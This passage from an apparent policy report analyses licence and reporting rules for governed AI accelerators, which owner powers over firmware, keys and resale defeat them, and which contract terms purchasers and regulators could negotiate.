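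The main argument against these designs is that the authoriser might abuse its power. A rule that applies to every chip is hard to use against one company, but a regulator can refuse a licence to anyone it chooses. A government could use that power to punish a critic or pressure a foreign customer. Requiring signatures from several governments would make this harder. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "baseline ruleset", which would always permit some uses, such as small-scale computing, without a licence. However, they warn that flaws in the baseline would be hard to fix, because nobody could force owners to update it.

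The chip also cannot detect what someone will do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a computer system for weaknesses, which performs the same computation whether its user intends to repair them or exploit them. A rule strict enough to stop the attacker might therefore stop the defender too.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. They argue that governments which believed this would impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make it less intrusive. This argument is reasonable if the hardware replaces inspections and reports that reveal more, but adding it to existing controls would only leave owners worse off.

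EFF's premise is still convincing for a PC whose owner wants to choose a browser. It is less convincing for data-centre chips under an export law or treaty meant to bind the owner. But EFF's worry about who would control the technology applies to both, and more strongly to a licence than to an attestation. A regulator that withholds a licence stops the chip from doing anything, while a bank that rejects an attestation withholds only its own service.

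### Two rules and eight owner powers

Suppose a company buys accelerators that are subject to one of two rules:

- Under the **licence rule**, a chip computes only with a current licence from a regulator.
- Under the **reporting rule**, the company must regularly send the regulator signed reports of what its chips have done. The chips keep working if it doesn't, but the regulator can impose a penalty.

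The licence rule survives an owner power if the company still cannot compute without the regulator's permission. The reporting rule survives if the regulator can still rely on the reports it receives and can act when none arrives. The table's entries come from analysing the published designs against each power, not from tests.

| Owner power | Licence rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Make the chip sign a false report | Survives if the regulator does not rely on reports to issue licences | Fails |
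| Run self-signed firmware | Fails if firmware checks the licence; survives if fixed circuits do | Survives only if a layer the owner cannot change reports the new firmware |
| Enrol a new signer | Fails if the new key can approve licences or the firmware that checks them | Survives if the report identifies the new signer and the regulator can reject it |
| Veto an update | Survives, but with outdated rules unless licences require current firmware | Survives if the report includes the firmware version |
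| Refuse to report | Survives | Survives if the regulator knows which chips should report and can penalise silence |
| Read the source code | Survives if the private keys stay secret | Survives on the same condition |
| Check the build | Survives if the check does not reveal private keys | Survives on the same condition |
| Transfer ownership | Survives if the new owner needs the regulator's approval for further licences | Survives if the new owner takes over the duty to report |

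### False reports, firmware and new signers

Owner Override would defeat a reporting rule, because it would let the company choose the contents of a signed report. A simple licence rule would still work, because the chip checks the regulator's signature itself without relying on a report. But if a regulator wanted evidence of how the company used its last licence before issuing another, the company could falsify that evidence. A limit on the total computation used to train a model would also fail, since each guarantee processor needs truthful records from the others to calculate the total.

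Whether owners can defeat a licence by signing their own firmware depends on whether the firmware enforces it. In offline licensing, the firmware contains the licence check, so an owner who can replace the firmware can remove the check. With embedded off-switches, the check is in the circuits, and Petrie's design treats everything outside the security blocks as untrusted, so the owner could sign other firmware without affecting the licence.

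A reporting rule can also allow self-signed firmware if the accelerator identifies it accurately, as SGX does with enclaves. The regulator can then decide whether to accept the result. The part that measures the firmware and signs the report would have to remain outside the owner's control.

Whether enrolling a new signer is safe also depends on what the new key can approve by itself. A company key that approves ordinary software does not affect either rule. A key that adds a second required signature, as in Caliptra, affects them only by giving the company a veto over updates. A company key that can approve licences by itself defeats the licence rule immediately, because the company can then license its own chips.

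### Vetoes and expiring licences

An owner who can decline firmware updates can prevent the regulator from tightening a chip's rules. If the regulator adds a restriction in a new firmware version and the owner doesn't install it, the chip still requires licences but keeps applying the old rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if updates are voluntary, owners can accept only those that give them more freedom.

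Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each licence to specify a minimum firmware version. The company can still veto an update and keep the old version, but the chip will stop working when its current licence runs out.

The length of the licence determines how quickly new rules take effect. If licences last three months and the company renews one the day before an update appears, it can keep the old rules for almost three months. Weekly licences would shorten the delay to a week, but the company would have to renew about 52 times a year instead of four.

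A reporting rule does not need this mechanism. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough when the chip only reports, because the report shows which version the chip is running. The regulator can then decide whether that version is still acceptable.

### Refusing to report

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, users of a system that only verifies claims would always know what they were verifying and could refuse, for instance if a demand was illegal. If they refused, the chip would keep working, which protects the company in a way the licence rule does not.

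The reporting rule therefore depends on enforcement outside the chip. The regulator needs a list of the company's chips to notice when one stops reporting, and it needs a penalty it can impose, such as a fine or a block on future purchases. Nvidia's requirement for cloud companies works in a similar way.

A regulator could also combine the two rules. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which the company gets its next licence only after auditors receive evidence that it complied. The company could still refuse to send the evidence, but its chips would then stop doing the work it bought them for. EFF's objection to voluntary attestation therefore applies fully here.

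*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that, for agreements between states, verification alone would probably be more stable than enforced rules. If one state is caught breaking the agreement, the other can immediately stop complying, which limits the advantage of cheating. Under enforced rules, the second state might be unable to remove the restrictions from its own chips quickly. Verification alone also gives governments no new power to switch off anyone's chips, which addresses much of the case against these designs.

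### Reading the code and checking the chip

The company can read all the source code without weakening either rule, because the code does not contain the private keys. Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open source because rival states would not otherwise trust it to be free of hidden surveillance or control functions. Publishing the code might also reveal a serious flaw, so the maker needs a way to deliver fixes.

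Published source code is of limited use if the chip runs different firmware. The company could check the signed firmware by compiling the published code and comparing the two hashes. This works only if the maker has set up the build so that the same code always produces an identical file. The company doesn't need a signing key to make the comparison.

A matching hash does not show that the circuits follow the published design. To check this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that experts take apart a sample of the components and compare them with the design documents. A laboratory could do this for many buyers at once. The sampled components should not return to service, and the regulator should stop accepting reports from them, in case the examination exposed their private keys.

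### Selling a licensed chip

If the company sells chip 4821, the licence check still works because the licence names the chip, not its owner. The buyer can use whatever allowance remains and then has to apply for a licence, which the regulator can refuse if the buyer is not approved. A short licence limits how long an unapproved buyer could use the chip, just as it limits how long an owner can delay an update.

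Under the reporting rule, the chip's signing key also stays the same after a sale, so the regulator can still recognise the chip. But the regulator needs to know about the sale, or it will hold the seller responsible for the buyer's reports. If the chip lets a new owner create a new identity key, as Caliptra does, the regulator also has to link the new key to the chip.

The buyer should receive only the powers that the seller had. A transfer that also let the buyer choose a new licence signer would defeat the licence rule, even if the seller had followed it.

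## What a purchaser of a governed accelerator can ask for

A purchaser has to negotiate most owner powers before delivery, because a vendor cannot later rewrite a fuse or make a chip check a second signature that its design does not support.

### Seven contract terms

Each of these terms addresses a problem that buyers have already had, or draws on a design that solves one:

1. The vendor lists every key the chip obeys, what each key can approve, who holds the private half and who can replace it. Many buyers of Dell's AMD servers did not know that the processors were permanently tied to Dell's key.
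2. New firmware needs the purchaser's signature as well as the vendor's, as in Caliptra, and each chip stores a hash of the purchaser's key. The vendor also supplies security fixes separately from new restrictions, because a customer who declines one of Nvidia's updates has to keep the old version's flaws.
3. The vendor uses the chip's reports only for purposes that the contract names, and the licence conditions set the same limit for the regulator. This adapts Bechtold's rule against misuse.
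4. The vendor publishes the firmware's source code and a build process that always produces an identical file. Nvidia's customers in China could not fully check its denial of a back door in the H20, because they could not read the source code.
5. The purchaser can replace its key with the next owner's, as the owner of an OpenTitan chip can, and the vendor supplies updates to the next owner. AMD processors fused to one key lose resale value because no such procedure exists.
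6. Every restriction has a date on which it ends or comes up for review. Owners of Windows RT tablets had no approved way to install another operating system, although Microsoft released no successor to Windows RT 8.1.
7. A named successor can sign fixes if the vendor fails. Cloudflare's AMD servers would keep running if the company that signs their firmware disappeared, but they would get no updates until someone else could sign them.

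The limit on the vendor's use of reports should state which reasons are permitted. Bechtold put forward, as one possible approach, a rule that would let services act on true reports only for security reasons. For an accelerator, the permitted reason could be enforcing a specific rule, such as a limit on where the chips may be. The vendor could not then use the reports to see how busy a customer's chips are before negotiating the next order. To guard against pretexts, the purchaser could also ask for written reasons for any penalty and the right to take the dispute to an arbitrator.

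A chip without a reliable clock cannot end a restriction on an agreed date by itself. Instead, the vendor could sign firmware without the restriction before delivery and leave it with a custodian, who would release it on that date. This works for restrictions the vendor chose, but a regulator would not want such firmware to exist for restrictions it requires, because a thief could use it to remove the restrictions from every chip.

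Some purchasers might also want Nvidia to put its public assurances in a warranty. In August 2025 the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The warranty would have to cover future firmware as well as the chips delivered. The maker of a licensed accelerator could promise only that the chip has no undisclosed way to disable it.

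The contract should also rule out unwritten conditions. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia staff had verbally told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. Nvidia has not confirmed this (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026)).

### A purchase of 4,096 accelerators

Suppose a company buys 4,096 accelerators and plans to use them for five years. A regulator issues licences that last three months, and the chips' firmware checks them. Only the regulator can sign licences, but there are three possible arrangements for signing firmware:

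- **Vendor-only keys:** the vendor signs it alone.
- **Dual signature:** the vendor and the company both have to sign it.
- **Owner-held keys:** the company signs it alone and has the source code.

| Event | Vendor-only keys | Dual signature | Owner-held keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year two: an update combines a security fix with a new restriction | 4,096 affected; the company can accept both or decline both | 4,096 affected; the same choice, but no chip can run the update without the company's signature | None, once the company builds a version with only the fix |
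| Year three: the company sells a quarter of the chips | 1,024 affected; the buyer gets updates from the vendor | 1,024 affected; the company replaces its key with the buyer's | 1,024 affected; the company replaces its key with the buyer's |
| Year four: the regulator stops issuing licences in one country | 512 stop; the company can move them or seek a refund | 512 stop; the same remedies | 512 lose their licences; the same lawful remedies, but the company could remove the licence check |
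| Year five: the vendor becomes insolvent | 3,072 get no fixes; the company needs a successor to the vendor | 3,072 get no fixes; the company needs a successor to the vendor | None, while the company can write and sign its own fixes |

In year two, the vendor's update fixes a flaw but also prevents more than 1,024 chips from working on one job, a limit the regulator did not ask for. With vendor-only keys, the company can decline to install the update, but a chip might come back from repair with it installed. A second signature prevents that but leaves the flaw unfixed. The company needs the term on separate security fixes to get the fix without the limit. If the regulator had ordered the limit, it could require the new version for every licence, and the company would lose the use of all 4,096 chips within three months if it refused the update.

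The sale at the end of year three is simplest with vendor-only keys, because the company has no firmware key to hand over. With a dual signature, the company can install the buyer's key if the chip keeps the owner hash in rewritable storage. If the hash is in fuses, the company has to sign every update for the buyer for the remaining two years. It could give the buyer its private key instead, but the buyer could then approve firmware for the 3,072 chips the company kept. To avoid this, the company could use a different key for each batch of 1,024 chips from the start and hand over only the key for the batch it sells. The buyer would still have to trust the company to destroy its copy. Under all three arrangements, the buyer also needs licences from the regulator.

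The export rules change midway through year four, when the company has 512 of its remaining chips in the affected country. If the rules don't allow the company to bring them home, the chips lose 18 of their planned 60 months of use, or 30%. At an invented price of $30,000 each, a proportional refund would be about $4.6 million. The vendor might reasonably object that it did not change the law. A promise to buy the chips back at a reduced price would split the loss between the company and the vendor, and the regulator would know where the chips went.

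A purchaser should ask for its deposit back if approved chips never arrive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. An export order can also take effect without notice. The US government used one in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest AI models, and Anthropic had to cut off all customers because it could not tell which were foreign (Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*).

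Suppose the vendor fails at the start of year five, after the company has moved the 512 chips to a permitted country, so all 3,072 are still in use. The chips keep running, and the regulator still issues licences. But if someone finds a serious flaw and the regulator stops licensing the old version, nobody can sign a replacement, and every chip stops within three months. The company's own signature isn't enough if the chips also require the vendor's.

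To prepare for this, the vendor could leave the source code, build tools and signing key with independent custodians at delivery. Waiting until the vendor is in financial trouble is risky, since a liquidator might sell the key or refuse to carry out the contract. A single custodian could leak the key, so the vendor could divide it among five custodians and require any three to act together to use it. Using a separate key for this order would be safer still, because that key could not approve firmware for other customers' chips.

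### Bargaining power

The largest cloud companies can influence a chip before it goes on sale. Google and Microsoft, for example, had engineers working on Caliptra. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, so they can credibly threaten to buy fewer from Nvidia. These companies do not publish their contracts with chip makers, so outsiders cannot tell what they have obtained. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement of November 2026 applies to neoclouds outside the United States, not to the large American cloud companies. This may reflect a lower risk of smuggling as well as greater bargaining power.

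States can put their demands in public tenders. The German government had the most success with the TPM when it could get what it wanted by choosing what to buy. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) took a similar approach in a tender for cloud services for EU institutions. It did not ask chip makers for keys, but some of its criteria resemble the contract terms above:

- the origin of the firmware and the country whose law governs it
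- the availability of source code and full technical documentation
- the ability to develop and apply security patches without vendors outside the EU
- the right to audit suppliers
- the ability to keep running securely if somebody demands that the service stop, or if a vendor withdraws support

The supply chain counted for 20% of a bidder's sovereignty score, more than any other category, so a bidder with no points for its supply chain could still have scored 80%. But the Commission also graded bidders from level 0 to level 4 in each category and rejected any bidder that fell below the minimum in even one.

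The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) reports that the Commission awarded the €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026. The minimum was level 2. If a provider at that level loses access to the underlying technology, its service continues but gets no more updates or security patches, according to the Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. The company in the example is in the same position after its vendor fails. The Commission called level 4, which allows no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU, "not today relevant" because Europe depends on particular supply chains for chips and hardware. Even a purchaser of this size could not avoid that dependence. The Commission also relied heavily on bidders' own declarations, which took its staff considerable effort to evaluate.

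In June 2026 the Commission proposed similar levels for public bodies across the EU in its Cloud and AI Development Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch" (The Next Web's *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*). According to the law firm Freshfields, a cloud provider at the second of the four levels would have to guarantee that no foreign actor could disrupt its service. The highest level would effectively require European hardware but would apply to only about 1% of public purchasing (Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*).

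The Vanguard USA reports that China has gone further and banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. A state can do this only if it has domestic suppliers or can manage with fewer chips. The ban does not give the data centres any keys, since a Chinese vendor can keep control of its firmware just as Nvidia does.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to the technology site Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A government with this concern might want access to the reports that a vendor collects from chips in its territory.

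Small providers have much less influence. Richard Rudometkin, the executive who told Martin that his server company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped with approvals, also called the new US export rules "another hurdle" and said they added a layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed background checks. A provider that needs Nvidia's scarce chips to stay in business is unlikely to reject a deal over its terms. It has a better chance with requests that are easy for the vendor to grant, such as a list of keys, written penalties and advance notice of new restrictions.

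Small buyers could gain influence by purchasing together. The EU proposal would encourage public bodies to consider joint purchasing, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Software developers can also help, as Linux did when it refused to support SGX machines with locked launch registers, which gave server makers a reason to leave the registers unlocked. But such pressure works only if customers care about the terms. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, a researcher says most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty.

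### Terms a regulator would have to refuse

Even a purchaser with enough influence over the vendor cannot have every term. A regulator would have to refuse the following, although it could usually offer something close:

| Term | Reason for refusing it | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can make the chip sign false reports | The regulator could not rely on any report, including an honest one | Accurate reports, with limits on their use |
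| The owner alone can sign the firmware that checks licences | The owner could remove the check | A second signature for the owner |
| The first firmware version stays licensed for five years | Any loophole in it would stay open for five years | Notice before a new version becomes compulsory, except in emergencies |
| The owner can sell chips without telling the regulator | An unapproved buyer could use the remaining allowance | Quick approval of qualified buyers |
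| Export restrictions end on a fixed date | Smugglers could store chips until then, and the danger might remain | A review date, with written reasons for any extension |
| The owner receives the licence-signing key if the vendor fails | The owner could license its own chips | A successor that the regulator approves |

Lawmakers have shown interest in controlling resale. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved in March 2026 would have the Commerce Department make rules for reporting unapproved transfers and changes of end user, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

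A regulator has little reason to object to a vendor providing a list of keys, publishing source code or limiting its own use of reports. If a purchaser cannot get these terms, the vendor's commercial interest is probably the obstacle. The regulator could overcome it by requiring every vendor to offer the same terms.

However, no contract with a vendor can settle a conflict between two governments. Suppose a European cloud provider has guaranteed its public customers that no foreign actor can disrupt its service. It could not keep that promise with accelerators that need a new US licence every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could control a chip's rules together, which might satisfy both governments if Europe had a say in the decisions. The purchaser could ask for this arrangement, but only the governments could agree to it.
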